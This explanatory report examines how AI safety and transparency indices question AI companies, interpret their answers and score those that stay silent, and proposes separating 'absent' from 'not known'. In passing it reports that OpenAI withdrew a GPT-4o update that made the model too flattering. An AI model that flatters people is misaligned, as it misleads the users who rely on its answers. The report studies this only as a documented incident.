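| Draft rules and standards | None yet, but companies may prepare for them early | Shanghai's draft standard for testing large models |
| Policy guidance | None in law, but it can affect subsidies and public contracts | The national AI development plan of 2017 |

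Even with the guide, all three Chinese companies received an F for risk assessment. According to the Institute, no binding national rule or standard in China explicitly covers the most severe risks from advanced AI. Shenzhen requires companies to assess high-risk uses in advance, but its regulations don't apply to the models of Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are based elsewhere. The Shanghai draft lists dangers such as biological weapons, deception and self-replication, but requires testing only for cyberattacks.

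It is debatable how much credit a company should get for obeying the law. A law with heavy fines is better evidence of what a company probably does than a pledge the company can withdraw. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. But obeying the law shows little about whether a company takes the initiative on safety. One of the Institute's reviewers took this view and called it "complete passivity" to leave the control of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance.

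The Institute says it isn't obvious whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow draft laws and standards, and it lets each panel member decide. As a result, two reviewers can grade the same Chinese company differently even if they agree on all the facts.

Even a binding law shows only that a company has a duty. If the law requires a security assessment, the company has probably carried one out, but outsiders don't know how thorough it was or what it found. Raters can also make the opposite mistake of treating a lack of public documentation as a lack of compliance. Of the five agents from Chinese companies in the AI Agent Index, only one had a documented safety framework, and only one had documented compliance with recognised standards. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* adds that these companies may comply without documenting it publicly.

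### Claims that outsiders cannot verify

Careful desk research can establish what a company has said, but often not whether it is true. The Future of Life Institute therefore has to accept official reports without verifying them, which it calls a significant limitation.

A rating that relies on companies' own reports also assumes that companies know the facts about their own products. When interviewers asked about Claude's possible role in a US military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the system had been used, so even a completely honest report from Anthropic could not have included that information.

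Reviewers can at least show readers which claims have outside support. The entry "HubSpot says that a security firm tested its agents" is safer than "a security firm tested HubSpot's agents", and it lets the next researcher see what still needs checking.

A lack of reports is harder to interpret. When the Institute's panel graded governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. That could mean that staff are content, that they are afraid to speak, or that few journalists have asked. All three companies received an F for governance, but the evidence can't show whether they treat whistleblowers worse than Meta, which received a D+ despite documented cases of suppressing dissent.

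A company can attract criticism by being open. OpenAI was the only one of the nine to tell the Institute when outside testing took place compared with internal use of its models. It said that outside testers had finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The Institute then recommended that OpenAI assess risks before its staff start using a model widely. The other eight may have tested earlier, later or not at all, but they had not said, so reviewers could not make the same criticism of them.

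## Asking the companies

Some facts about a company aren't in any public document, so reviewers have to ask for them. The Future of Life Institute emails a questionnaire to every company it plans to grade. Wan and colleagues ask companies for a report covering all 100 indicators in the Transparency Index. The AI Agent Index writes its entries first, then asks developers to correct them.

### Three requests and who answered

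| | AI Safety Index | Transparency Index | AI Agent Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company receives | 35 questions, mostly multiple choice | A template with 100 indicators and sample answers | A draft entry with 45 fields |
| What it has to do | Tick options and explain some of them | Write an answer to each indicator | Point out mistakes |
| Time | 18 days in 2025; in 2026, about six weeks from the email (20 April) to the evidence cut-off | Four weeks, plus up to two more on request | Four weeks |
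| Responses | 5 of 9 companies | 7 of 23 companies | 23% of companies, with substantive comments on 4 of 30 products |

These response rates are hard to compare because the requests take different amounts of work. A few people can tick boxes in an afternoon, while 100 written answers may need approval from several departments. The AI Agent Index's 23% is also ambiguous, because a developer that read its draft entry, found no mistakes and didn't reply looks the same as one that never opened the email.

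The Transparency Index's own figures are easier to compare over time. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies it contacted wrote reports, but in 2025 only 7 of 23 did. Changes to the list of companies may explain part of the drop, but they don't explain why Anthropic and Mistral stopped writing reports.

The Future of Life Institute received five responses in each of its last two editions, but not from the same five companies.

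| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Answered | Answered |
| OpenAI | Answered | Answered |
| Google DeepMind | Answered | Answered, but skipped whistleblowing |
| Z.ai | Answered, but skipped whistleblowing | Answered, but skipped whistleblowing |
| xAI | Answered | No answer |
| Meta | No answer | Answered |
| Alibaba Cloud | No answer | No answer |
| DeepSeek | No answer | No answer |
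| Mistral | Not in the index | No answer |

*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the Institute's press release for the Winter edition, called the five responses "a win for transparency" and said that five companies had taken part "for the first time". This probably means that five was a record, not that all five were new, because the Institute later wrote that xAI had been answering since the early editions. Half a year later, five of nine companies answered, compared with five of eight in the Winter edition. Meta had started answering and xAI had stopped.

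Partial responses also count the same as full ones. Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions, which make up 16 of the 35 in the Summer questionnaire.

### What a questionnaire can reveal

The other questions cover testing by outsiders before release (7), the use of new models inside the company (3), and safety practices and teams (9). The instructions and section headings both give the total as 34 because the Future of Life Institute added a question on outside testing without updating them. Each company gets a personal link, which its staff can share, and can skip any question. The Institute tells companies in advance that it will publish every answer. Readers can then check the answers, but companies are likely to word them as carefully as a press release.

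The greatest strength of fixed options is that they let a company answer with a plain "no". The Institute asked whether companies have a written policy to notify the authorities if tests show that a model is too dangerous to release, and OpenAI ticked "No policy". Companies seldom publish the fact that they lack a policy, so a desk researcher who found nothing would not know whether OpenAI had no such policy or kept it private.

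A good follow-up question can also test an earlier answer. The Institute asks whether a company commissioned tests from organisations with no financial or governance ties to it. In Summer 2026 it added a question about what ties each tester had. The first question alone would have produced a "yes" from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but their responses to the second differed. OpenAI had named eight testers, but listed only three as having no financial ties: the US and British government testing institutes and METR, a non-profit. Google DeepMind explained that it pays its testers, but that the payments don't depend on their conclusions. Meta had named Scale AI among its testers and left the new question blank. The omission matters because Wan and colleagues mention a "major acquisition of Scale AI by Meta" in 2025.

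Asking the same questions in each edition shows changes over time. In Winter 2025 Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy was not public and that it expected to share more soon. By the summer it had published a policy on reporting breaches of its safety framework. OpenAI first listed current employees and contractors as protected from retaliation under its policy. Six months later it also listed research partners, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower. The policy is public, so researchers can check whether OpenAI widened it or only interpreted it more broadly.

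### Options that do not fit

Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare only if companies understand the options in the same way. Google DeepMind and Meta each have internal whistleblowing policies and a public code of conduct. In Winter 2025 Google DeepMind ticked "Public WB policy" and linked to its code. In Summer 2026 Meta ticked "Non-public policy exists" and also linked to its code. Someone who counted the ticks would conclude that Google DeepMind is open about its policy and Meta is not, although the two companies described much the same arrangement.

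The design of a questionnaire form can sometimes distort a company's answer. When OpenAI typed an explanation of its ties to testers, the form automatically selected the option that one or more testers had "financial, governance, or other dependencies". OpenAI noted this in its answer, but a table of only the selected options would have made it look as if the company had admitted to such dependencies.

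In another case, the Institute asked which kinds of retaliation a company's policy explicitly prohibits, and offered a list that included dismissal, demotion and pay cuts. OpenAI ticked none of them, replying that its policy forbids retaliation and that the law already counts these acts as retaliation. That is a reasonable legal answer, but the Institute had asked about explicit wording because an employee deciding whether to report a problem may not know the law and would find a list in the policy useful.

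The Institute asked Anthropic in both winter and summer whether it had a plan to keep highly advanced AI safe and under control. In the winter, Anthropic said it had a public plan and linked to its safety framework. In the summer, it chose "Yes, internally". The Institute asked companies that chose this option to explain why their plan was not public, but Anthropic gave no reason and only linked to a different document. It isn't clear whether Anthropic now has a private plan or chose the wrong option by mistake.

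### Skipped questions and links

Google DeepMind and Z.ai both skipped the whistleblowing section by ticking "No changes since last year". Readers can look up Google DeepMind's detailed answers from the winter, but Z.ai had ticked "Prefer not to answer" then, so it has no earlier answers to consult. The Institute could avoid this by offering the option only to companies that answered last time, and by reprinting the old answers next to the new ones.

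A single unanswered question can be more informative than a skipped section. Meta answered several questions about its whistleblowing policy, including which concerns it covers and whom it protects, but left blank the one about whether its contracts could stop current or former staff from speaking about safety risks. The Institute's reviewers had criticised Meta for enforcing this kind of agreement. A journalist or regulator might ask the question again, though the blank is not evidence that Meta's other contracts contain such terms.

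Anthropic often replied with links. When asked which emergency measures it had in place, it ticked none of the five listed and referred the Institute to its safety framework, another compliance document and its transparency website. The instructions allow links, and a published document is better evidence than a tick. But the Institute sends the questionnaire to fill gaps in public documents, so an answer that only points back to them doesn't help much. The panel must still work out which of the five measures Anthropic has.

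The Institute's mistakes made some answers harder to interpret. It asked about outside testing of each company's most capable public model, but the list of models under this request was still from Winter 2025. The list included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were no longer the latest models, and left out Mistral. OpenAI and Google DeepMind ignored the list and said they were describing GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

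Z.ai didn't specify a model. In the winter it had reported that CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, tested its model before release. In the summer it said it had commissioned no independent testing. If both answers were about GLM-4.6, the model on the list, they conflict. If the second was about a newer model, Z.ai may have stopped commissioning such tests. An up-to-date list would have settled which was true.

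### Checking the answers

Readers can check some answers against others from the same company, and this is worth doing before relying on them.

Z.ai's answers contain several contradictions. In Winter 2025 it ticked that it had published a safety framework and was still putting it into practice. In Summer 2026 it ticked that it had not published one, which agrees with the Institute's own research. The Institute also asked about task-specific fine-tuning, which here means training a model further in a dangerous skill to find out how dangerous it could become. In the winter Z.ai claimed to have done this for at least three kinds of risk, but named only one when asked which. By the summer it claimed no more than two, and again named one. These look more like careless answers than attempts to deceive, since the later ones are less flattering. It would be unfair to call Z.ai less reliable than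 Alibaba or DeepSeek, which gave no answers that anyone could check.

A company's explanation can also contradict the box it ticked. The Institute asked whether companies had released the same version of their model that they last tested for safety. Google DeepMind ticked the box for having changed the model afterwards and described all the changes in its documentation. But it explained that the changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro were very minor and that the model card had not mentioned them. The fuller report it offered as meeting the standard was about the previous model, Gemini 3 Pro. Anyone who records only the tick will credit the company with a disclosure that, by its own account, was missing from the newer model's card.

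The same explanation appears in OpenAI's column in place of its answer. This must be a copying error, because the explanation discusses Gemini. In the winter, OpenAI answered that it had released the version it tested, but its summer answer is missing. A researcher who copies the table into a spreadsheet could easily record that OpenAI changed GPT-5.5 after its final tests.

The hardest answers to judge are ticked boxes about internal practices with no supporting details. Z.ai ticked all five emergency measures, including a named incident commander, a 24-hour duty roster and a live drill in the past year, without elaborating. OpenAI described its arrangements in its own words and mentioned withdrawing an update to GPT-4o after finding that it made the model too flattering. People outside the company could see that withdrawal, so OpenAI's answer is better evidence, though Z.ai's looks better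 in a table. The Institute later praised Z.ai for "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure", perhaps partly because of these ticks. The Institute could ask for one checkable detail with each tick, such as the date of the last drill.

### Answers in the company's own words

The Transparency Index avoids ill-fitting options by having companies write their own answers. Wan and colleagues also urged companies to make each answer complete instead of linking to other documents. IBM, for example, copied the results of its risk tests into its report. This saves readers a search, but they still need to check details. The results that Wan and colleagues quote are for Granite 3.0, while IBM chose Granite 3.3 for the Index.

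Answers have become longer since 2023, but some of the extra text contains no new information. AI21 Labs replaced its figures for energy use and carbon emissions with two links and a statement that its computing providers have sustainability programmes. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary. Amazon acknowledged that it doesn't disclose the information for 33 indicators, and Google did the same for 30.

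Google sometimes gave specific reasons for withholding information, which are more useful than a standard refusal because outsiders can dispute them. For instance, it said the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental impact. That is a fair reason to treat such figures cautiously, but IBM and Writer both disclosed the energy and water they used in training. Google also argued that figures for computing power could reveal trade secrets when combined with other facts about a model. This is harder for outsiders to assess, because Google has much more to lose from copying than Writer does.

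Companies that wrote their own reports scored about 54 on average in 2025, against 25 for those whose reports the Index team wrote. The gap was widest on inputs such as training data and computing power. For 59% of those indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports earned any points. No search could have found some of this information, such as an organisation chart. But IBM alone earned every point on inputs, and the companies that wrote reports already seemed more open, so the gap overstates how much a typical company would gain by writing one.

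### The company review period

Raters can also ask companies to respond to draft results. In August 2025, Wan and colleagues began sending all 13 companies their draft results, with the evidence, score and reason for each indicator. Of the six companies that had not written reports, two, Anthropic and DeepSeek, took part in the discussion. Companies had one week to give a first response, and many then exchanged long emails with the team and met its members online. The team also sent out the final reports for a last check before publishing them.

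During this stage, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by an average of 9.71 points. The final average was 40.69, so the drafts must have averaged about 31, and nearly a quarter of the final points came from this stage. AI21 Labs gained the most, going from 47 to 66. The team made a few of the changes to keep its scoring more consistent across companies.

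Some of the increase must come from correcting errors, since the team's own searches had missed public information that its AI agent found. If a company points out a public document that the team missed, the new score is more accurate.

That explanation doesn't work as well for AI21 Labs, which wrote its own report. The team may have misread some of the company's answers, but AI21 Labs could also see why each answer had failed and write a better one. Another company with the same practices but nobody free to spend weeks on emails would have kept its lower score. Wan and colleagues accept that scores depend considerably on how much effort companies make.

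A transparency index can fairly reward a company's effort when the company discloses a fact that was not public before, because everyone can now read it. The reward is unfair only when two companies have already published the same information and just one of them tells the reviewers where it is. The average rise of 9.71 points combines both cases. The team could separate them by recording, for each changed score, whether the evidence was public before the company saw its draft. This should be feasible, since the team counted newly disclosed information in the 2024 edition.

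A review period also corrects more of the errors that lowered a company's score than of those that raised it, because the company has little reason to report the second kind. Draft scores probably contain both. After the review, an active company's score may therefore be slightly too high, while the score of a company that didn't respond still contains both kinds of error. Reviewers could reduce this bias by rechecking some of the points a company received whenever it disputes the points it didn't.

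The AI Agent Index gives developers less reason to take part, because it has no scores for them to raise. Its team used the comments it received, but got no substantive ones for 26 of the 30 products, so readers can't assume that those products' developers agreed with their entries.

The Future of Life Institute collects companies' answers before its panel starts grading, and its description of its method doesn't mention a later chance for companies to check the evidence. The institute could show each company the evidence about it but leave out the draft grades, since seeing those might lead companies to lobby the panel. OpenAI would then probably have noticed that its column contained an answer about Gemini.

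## Scoring companies that do not answer

Four of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index did not answer its questionnaire, and 16 of the 23 that Wan and colleagues contacted sent no report. Reviewers still have to decide how to score those companies. Their decision can move a company from the middle of a ranking to the bottom without any new evidence about it.

### Five ways to treat a missing answer

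| What the reviewer does | What this assumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Counts missing information as zero | The company lacks whatever nobody can find | The AI Safety Index's whistleblowing score |
| Scores public evidence alone | Public documents cover most of what matters, and the reviewer has found them | Six companies in the 2025 Transparency Index |
| Reuses old answers | Nothing has changed since | xAI in the whistleblowing score |
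| Reports "unknown" or a range | Readers will accept a result that may not rank the companies | "None found" in the AI Agent Index |
| Leaves the company out | The missing companies resemble the ones with scores | Ten companies in the 2025 Transparency Index |

In a pure disclosure index, it is correct to count silence as zero. If an indicator measures whether the public can find out what a company pays its data workers, and the public can't, the company should score zero. Counting silence as zero becomes a problem when an indicator concerns conduct.

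The AI Safety Index grades companies on both information sharing and governance, and its grading scales treat the two alike. For information sharing, an F means that a company withholds or distorts safety information, which may fairly describe a company that answers nobody. For governance, an F means "No credible accountability framework; governance absent or nominal". A panel member who has seen no evidence can't know whether that is true, but the scale has no grade for "not enough evidence". Silence can also lower a company's grades in two ways, because answering the questionnaire is itself an indicator under information sharing, and missing answers leave the panel with fewer facts in other domains.

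The best argument for scoring silence as 0 is that it gives companies a reason to answer. No honest answer can then lower the score, so even a company with a weak policy gains by describing it. If the reviewer wrote "unknown" instead, that company might prefer "unknown" to a 2. But the incentive applies only to the score. When OpenAI mentioned its broad internal use of a new model, the Institute publicly advised it to evaluate the risks of such use beforehand, but gave no such advice to the companies that didn't answer.

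Reusing old answers is reasonable when the company confirms them. Google DeepMind confirmed its answers in Summer 2026 by ticking "No changes since last year". xAI didn't reply, so nobody outside xAI knows whether its winter answers still hold. A policy can change in six months, as OpenAI's longer list of protected people suggests.

### How the whistleblowing score works

The Future of Life Institute applies the zero rule most visibly when it rates the quality of whistleblowing policies. It uses 29 items, most of them from international standards such as the EU's Whistleblowing Directive and a few that it added for AI. It scores each item from 0 to 10 using published policies, codes of conduct, safety frameworks and questionnaire answers, and gives 0 where it has no information. It then averages the scores within each of five groups of items, and averages the five results.

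Some items count more than others because the groups differ in size. A 10 on one of the four AI items adds 0.5 to the final score, while a 10 on one of the eight items about reporting channels adds 0.25.

The table recalculates the scores from the Institute's item ratings. It omits DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have 0 on every item.

| Group (number of items) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Alibaba Cloud | Mistral |
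|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting channels and coverage (8) | 8.3 | 8.4 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Protection from retaliation (7) | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Investigations (5) | 3.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Running and checking the system (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI safety (4) | 10 | 5.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recalculated score | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
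| Published score | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Three of the published scores don't follow from the ratings. For Google DeepMind, the Institute gives the AI group an average of 9, although all four ratings in it are 10. Probably someone changed a rating and didn't update the average. For Mistral, it gives the first group an average of 2, but Mistral has a 2 on two of the eight items and 0 on the rest, so the average should be 0.5. A spreadsheet that skipped the empty items instead of counting them as 0 would produce a 2, though the final score would then be 0.4, not 0.5.

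These errors are small, but correcting one of them moves Google DeepMind ahead of Anthropic, which leads on the published scores. Adding up the ratings without grouping them gives Google DeepMind 171 points out of 290, Anthropic 170 and OpenAI 169, so the three are effectively tied.

A much larger gap separates the companies on which the Institute had good evidence from the rest. The four that had published a detailed policy, or had recently given or confirmed detailed answers, score between 4.7 and 5.7, while the other five score between 0 and 1. No company scores in between, which suggests that the scores partly reflect how much evidence the Institute had, and not only the quality of the policies.

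Google DeepMind scored 5.6 without publishing its policy because it answered the questions. That is defensible, since the Institute assesses the openness of policies under a separate indicator. The comparison with Anthropic's 5.7 is still slightly uneven, because the Institute could read Anthropic's policy but relied mostly on Google DeepMind's description of its own.

Even Anthropic's score is partly uncertain. Anthropic told the Institute that, besides its published policy, it has an internal one that covers violations of the law and of company rules more broadly. That internal policy, which outsiders can't read, may include some of the 11 items on which Anthropic scores 0.

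xAI has 21 zeros. It had answered questions about its whistleblowing arrangements in the winter, so some of these zeros may reflect what it said and others what it left out. A reader of the score sheet can't tell which.

Mistral says on its website that it has a formal whistleblower policy and an anonymous channel for reporting problems. The Institute gave it 2 out of 10 for anonymous reporting. OpenAI got 0 on the same item, although it had told the Institute that its policy allows anonymous reporting with technical protections. The item also requires a way for investigators to write back, which may explain OpenAI's 0 but not why Mistral scored higher. OpenAI's 0 does not mean that it has no anonymous reporting or that no information was available.

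Z.ai skipped the whistleblowing questions and got 0.0. So did DeepSeek, which didn't return the questionnaire at all.

The expert panel doesn't have to follow these scores. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies score almost the same, but the panel gave Anthropic a B for governance and Google DeepMind a C- because that domain also covers legal structure and the treatment of past whistleblowers. Still, panel members saw the scores while grading, and it is easy to mistake "0.0" for a real score when it means "no data".

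### The lowest and highest possible score for Mistral

A range of possible scores shows how little the Institute knows about a company that does not answer. Counting every unknown item as 0 gives Mistral its lowest possible score, 0.1.

Mistral's score would be highest if it kept its two ratings of 2 and deserved a 10 on each of the other 27 items. The first group would then average (2 + 2 + 6 × 10) ÷ 8 = 8, and the other four groups would average 10. The final score would be (8 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 10) ÷ 5 = 9.6.

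A maximum of 9.6 is unrealistic, since no company comes close to it. If we assume that Mistral does no better on each unknown item than the best of the nine companies does on that item, its maximum falls to 7.4. If we make the stricter assumption that Mistral's whole policy is no better than the best one in the index, the maximum is 5.8. Even then, Mistral could be nearly last or level with the leaders. The Institute can justify saying that Mistral discloses almost nothing about its policy, but not that the policy is worse than Meta's.

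Reviewers can also use the range to decide what to ask first. The four AI items account for 2 of the 9.5 points between Mistral's lowest and highest scores. A company that won't complete 16 questions on whistleblowing might still answer an email asking only those four, which would narrow the range by about a fifth.

### When silence is bad news

Economists have an argument for assuming the worst about a silent company. Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) reasoned that a seller with good news will want to prove it, so buyers can infer that a seller who proves nothing has bad news.

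Suppose four companies have whistleblowing policies worth 2, 4, 6 and 8 points. Outsiders know these four values but not which company has which policy. If all four stay silent, outsiders will assume each policy is worth the average, 5. The companies with 6 and 8 would do better by publishing, so they publish. Outsiders now know that the silent companies have 2 and 4, and assume 3 for each. The company with 4 therefore publishes too. Only the company with 2 is still silent, so outsiders can infer its score.

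If this always happened, the zero rule would be close to correct, and reviewers wouldn't need questionnaires. But the argument holds only if companies can disclose at no cost, outsiders can check what they disclose, and everyone knows the companies have the information.

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) drops the assumption that companies lose nothing by publishing. Suppose four companies' policies merit scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, and each company would lose the equivalent of 2.5 points by publishing, perhaps in lawyers' time or secrets lost to rivals. The company with 8 publishes because it keeps 5.5, whereas outsiders would assume it had the average score of 5 if it stayed silent. Outsiders then assume that each silent company has 4, the average of 2, 4 and 6. The company with 6 would keep only 3.5 by publishing, so it stays silent even though its policy is better than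 average.

Ronald Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, considered companies that may have nothing to disclose. Suppose disclosure is again free, but there is an even chance that any given company has never assessed its own policy and so can't prove how good it is. Outsiders can't distinguish a company that doesn't know from one that is hiding something, so they will rate a silent company at about 4.3, which is low but not the minimum. A company that knows it has a 4 can then hide among those that don't know.

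The argument also holds only if readers notice silence and are suspicious of it. In laboratory experiments for *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had some players decide whether to reveal a number to others, who then had to guess it. Players often hid low numbers, and the others guessed too high when they weren't shown a number. Readers of company ratings may likewise judge a silent company too favorably, especially if the ratings leave it out.

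### Testing the argument on AI companies

Most of the companies that Wan and colleagues contacted sent no report. Google and Amazon did, but withheld information on about a third of the indicators. If AI companies had nothing to lose by disclosing and outsiders always punished silence, nearly all of them would answer nearly every question.

The reasons companies gave for declining suggest that they were mostly put off by the work involved. Wan and colleagues report three reasons, without saying which company gave which. One company said that its team was too busy, which is plausible because the report requires 100 written answers. Companies' responses to different requests also support this explanation. Anthropic and Z.ai both returned the Future of Life Institute's easier questionnaire, but neither wrote a report for the Transparency Index, so whether a company responds evidently depends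 on the request as well as on the company.

Another company said it doesn't see itself as an AI developer. If that is sincere, it didn't answer because it thinks the questions are meant for others, and reviewers can't infer anything about its practices from its silence. Reviewers could test the claim by checking whether the company has released its own foundation model.

The third company said that this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for companies that sell mainly to businesses. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. A more plausible argument is that such companies can answer customers' questions privately, under contract, and so have less to gain from answering in public. If so, a company that doesn't answer publicly may still have good answers.

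Companies that did submit reports also explained why they withheld particular facts. Besides trade secrets, Google mentioned the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the sources a company trains on. Wan and colleagues add that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, a reason companies are less likely to give. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. With sums like that at stake, a company might refuse to list its data even if it believed all of it was lawful.

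Training data also provides the best evidence for Grossman and Milgrom's account, in which a company with good news discloses it and the company with the next-best news then follows. IBM was the only company to disclose which data it had licensed, and its advertising points out that some other models were trained on pirated data, plainly to make buyers wonder about its rivals. But no other company has followed by disclosing its licensed sources, perhaps because the others risk more from lawsuits and lost secrets than IBM does, or because their customers haven't asked.

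Companies were also more willing to publish flattering results. Twelve of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index published tests of their models' capabilities, but only four published tests of the risks when they released the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that high capability scores attract customers, while risk findings could help people sue. If so, a company might keep its risk findings private even if they are unremarkable.

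For some questions, outsiders can't be sure the company has an answer. For example, no company disclosed how much its test questions overlap with its training data. Some may have measured the overlap and disliked the result, but others may never have measured it. Dye described this situation, and a reviewer can't resolve it by assuming the worst.

Withholding a whistleblowing policy is better grounds for suspicion. Every company knows whether it has one, and publishing it takes very little work and reveals no trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published theirs. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that its policy was not public. When asked on the form for the reason, Meta answered that it summarises the policy in its code of conduct, which does not explain why it hasn't published the policy itself.

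The inference can fail even here. Google DeepMind doesn't publish its policy either, but the policy, as the company describes it, scores about as well as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. If the company had not answered the questionnaire, a reader who followed Grossman and Milgrom would have put its policy at the bottom.

A company's silence is some evidence that the true answer is unfavorable, but how much depends on the question. Silence deserves the most weight when the company must know the answer and could easily publish it, as with a whistleblowing policy or the existence of a safety framework. It deserves little when an answer could hurt the company in a lawsuit or help a competitor, or when the company may not have the facts. The evidence is not strong enough in either case to justify treating "not known" as "absent".

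### Leaving out ten of 23 companies

Reviewers who leave out a silent company avoid making a false statement about it, but they may distort the average. Wan and colleagues name nine of the ten companies they contacted but didn't score. 01.AI, Adobe, Apple, Baidu, Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia declined, and Stability AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) never replied.

The 13 companies with scores have a total of 529 points, an average of 41. If the other 10 had all scored 0, the average for all 23 companies would be 23 (529 ÷ 23). If they had all scored 100, it would be 66. Both extremes are unrealistic, and there are better guesses.

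| If the ten missing companies had scored on average ... | Average for all 23 |
|---|---|
| 18, like the four companies that neither sent a report nor discussed their draft scores | 31 |
| 25, like all six companies that sent no report | 34 |
| 41, like all 13 companies with scores | 41 |
| 54, like the seven companies that sent reports | 47 |

The ten companies resemble the non-reporting companies more than the reporting ones, so an average in the low thirties seems most likely. The published figure therefore probably overstates how open the industry is.

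A company's earlier scores can't reliably show how it would have scored if it had answered. Microsoft and Stability AI both scored near the average of 58 in 2024, when they did send reports, but so did Meta, Mistral and IBM, whose scores a year later were 31, 18 and 95.

The 2024 edition had a similar bias. Bommasani and colleagues contacted 19 developers and scored only the 14 that sent reports, leaving out 01.AI, Cohere, Databricks, Inflection and xAI. With those five included, the average would have been between 43 and 69. It would probably have been below the published 58, since Inflection scored well below the average in 2023 and xAI scored only 14 when the team first assessed it in 2025.

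The two editions therefore treated companies that did not respond differently. In 2025 the team scored six companies that had sent no report. Under the 2024 rule it would have left them out and published an average of 54 instead of 41. Most of the fall from 58 therefore depends on the decision to score these companies, though this overlaps with the change in the list of companies and isn't an additional cause. The team was right to score the six, since an index of leading AI developers without Anthropic, DeepSeek or xAI would be much less useful.

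Leaving companies out also affects which ones attract criticism. xAI and Midjourney can be criticized for sharing last place with 14 points, while Apple and Nvidia don't appear in the ranking. The team scored six non-reporting companies, chosen for their importance or to cover a region or type of model, so a company it considers less essential can avoid a low score by declining. Reviewers could easily list the missing companies below the ranking, each marked "declined" or "no reply", which would make declining less comfortable.

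### Whether companies that answer score higher

The seven companies that sent reports for the 2025 Transparency Index have a higher average score than the six that didn't, but the two groups overlap. If we pair each company that sent a report with each that didn't, the one that sent a report has the higher score in 37 of the 42 pairs.

| Sent a report | Score | Sent no report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
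| IBM | 95 | Anthropic | 46 |
| Writer | 72 | DeepSeek | 32 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Alibaba | 26 |
| Google | 41 | Mistral | 18 |
| Amazon | 39 | Midjourney | 14 |
| OpenAI | 35 | xAI | 14 |
| Meta | 31 | | |
| Median | 41 | Median | 22 |

Companies that sent no report tended to score lower than those that did, but Anthropic is the main exception. It outscored Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, which all sent reports. DeepSeek, which also sent none, beat Meta by one point.

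Much of the gap comes from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. The other four companies that sent reports average 36.5, only 11.5 points above the companies that sent none.

Only Anthropic and DeepSeek skipped the report but took part in the discussion of their draft scores. They average 39, slightly more than Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. The four that did neither average 18. Discussing the draft may help a score nearly as much as writing the report, or more open companies may be more willing to talk. There are too few companies to tell these explanations apart. Still, the scores suggest that reviewers should record how far each company took part, not just whether it answered.

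Two companies changed whether they answered the AI Safety Index questionnaire between editions. Meta began to answer and rose from D to D+, while xAI stopped and fell from D to F. Meta had also published a more detailed safety framework, so answering may not explain its higher grade. Grades also fell for Z.ai, which answered both times, and for DeepSeek, which did not answer either time. The Future of Life Institute could measure the effect of answering by asking its panel to grade a few companies twice, with and without their answers.

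### Keeping "absent" apart from "not known"

Reviewers in other fields have dealt with this problem for longer. CDP, a non-profit that asks thousands of companies to report on their environmental impact, grades companies from A to D- if they provide enough information to assess. It reserves F for those that provide too little information or don't respond, and it explains that an F does not mean a company has failed at environmental stewardship.

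CDP's category is sound, but "No answer" would be a clearer label than F or any other letter. Most people know F as a failing grade, and many will see the letter without the explanation. The risk of confusion is greater for AI companies, because an F in the AI Safety Index does mean that the panel judged the company's performance to be failing.

Ranking Digital Rights rates internet and telephone companies. For each question, its researchers record "no disclosure found" when their search turns up nothing, and "no" when a company has published something on the subject that doesn't meet the standard. Neither result earns credit, but readers can tell them apart. The AI Agent Index makes much the same distinction with "None found" and "None".

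An index of AI companies could adopt the following rule for any indicator about conduct.

| Entry | When to use it | Counts in the lowest score as | Counts in the highest score as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated | The reviewer has evidence of the practice | The rating | The rating |
| Known to be absent | The company says it lacks the practice, or other good evidence shows this | 0 | 0 |
| Not known | The reviewer has looked and asked, and still can't tell | 0 | Full marks |

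The Future of Life Institute's evidence on warning governments about dangerous models shows the difference this would make. OpenAI had answered "No policy", while the Institute found no information for xAI and Mistral. All three would look the same under the zero rule, but this rule would mark OpenAI's entry "known to be absent" and the others "not known". Readers could then see that OpenAI has a gap and that xAI and Mistral still need to be asked.

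A reviewer needs some judgement to score a policy that omits a protection. If the company says the document is its complete policy, the reviewer can record the protection as absent. If the company mentions another, internal policy, as Anthropic does, "not known" is more accurate.

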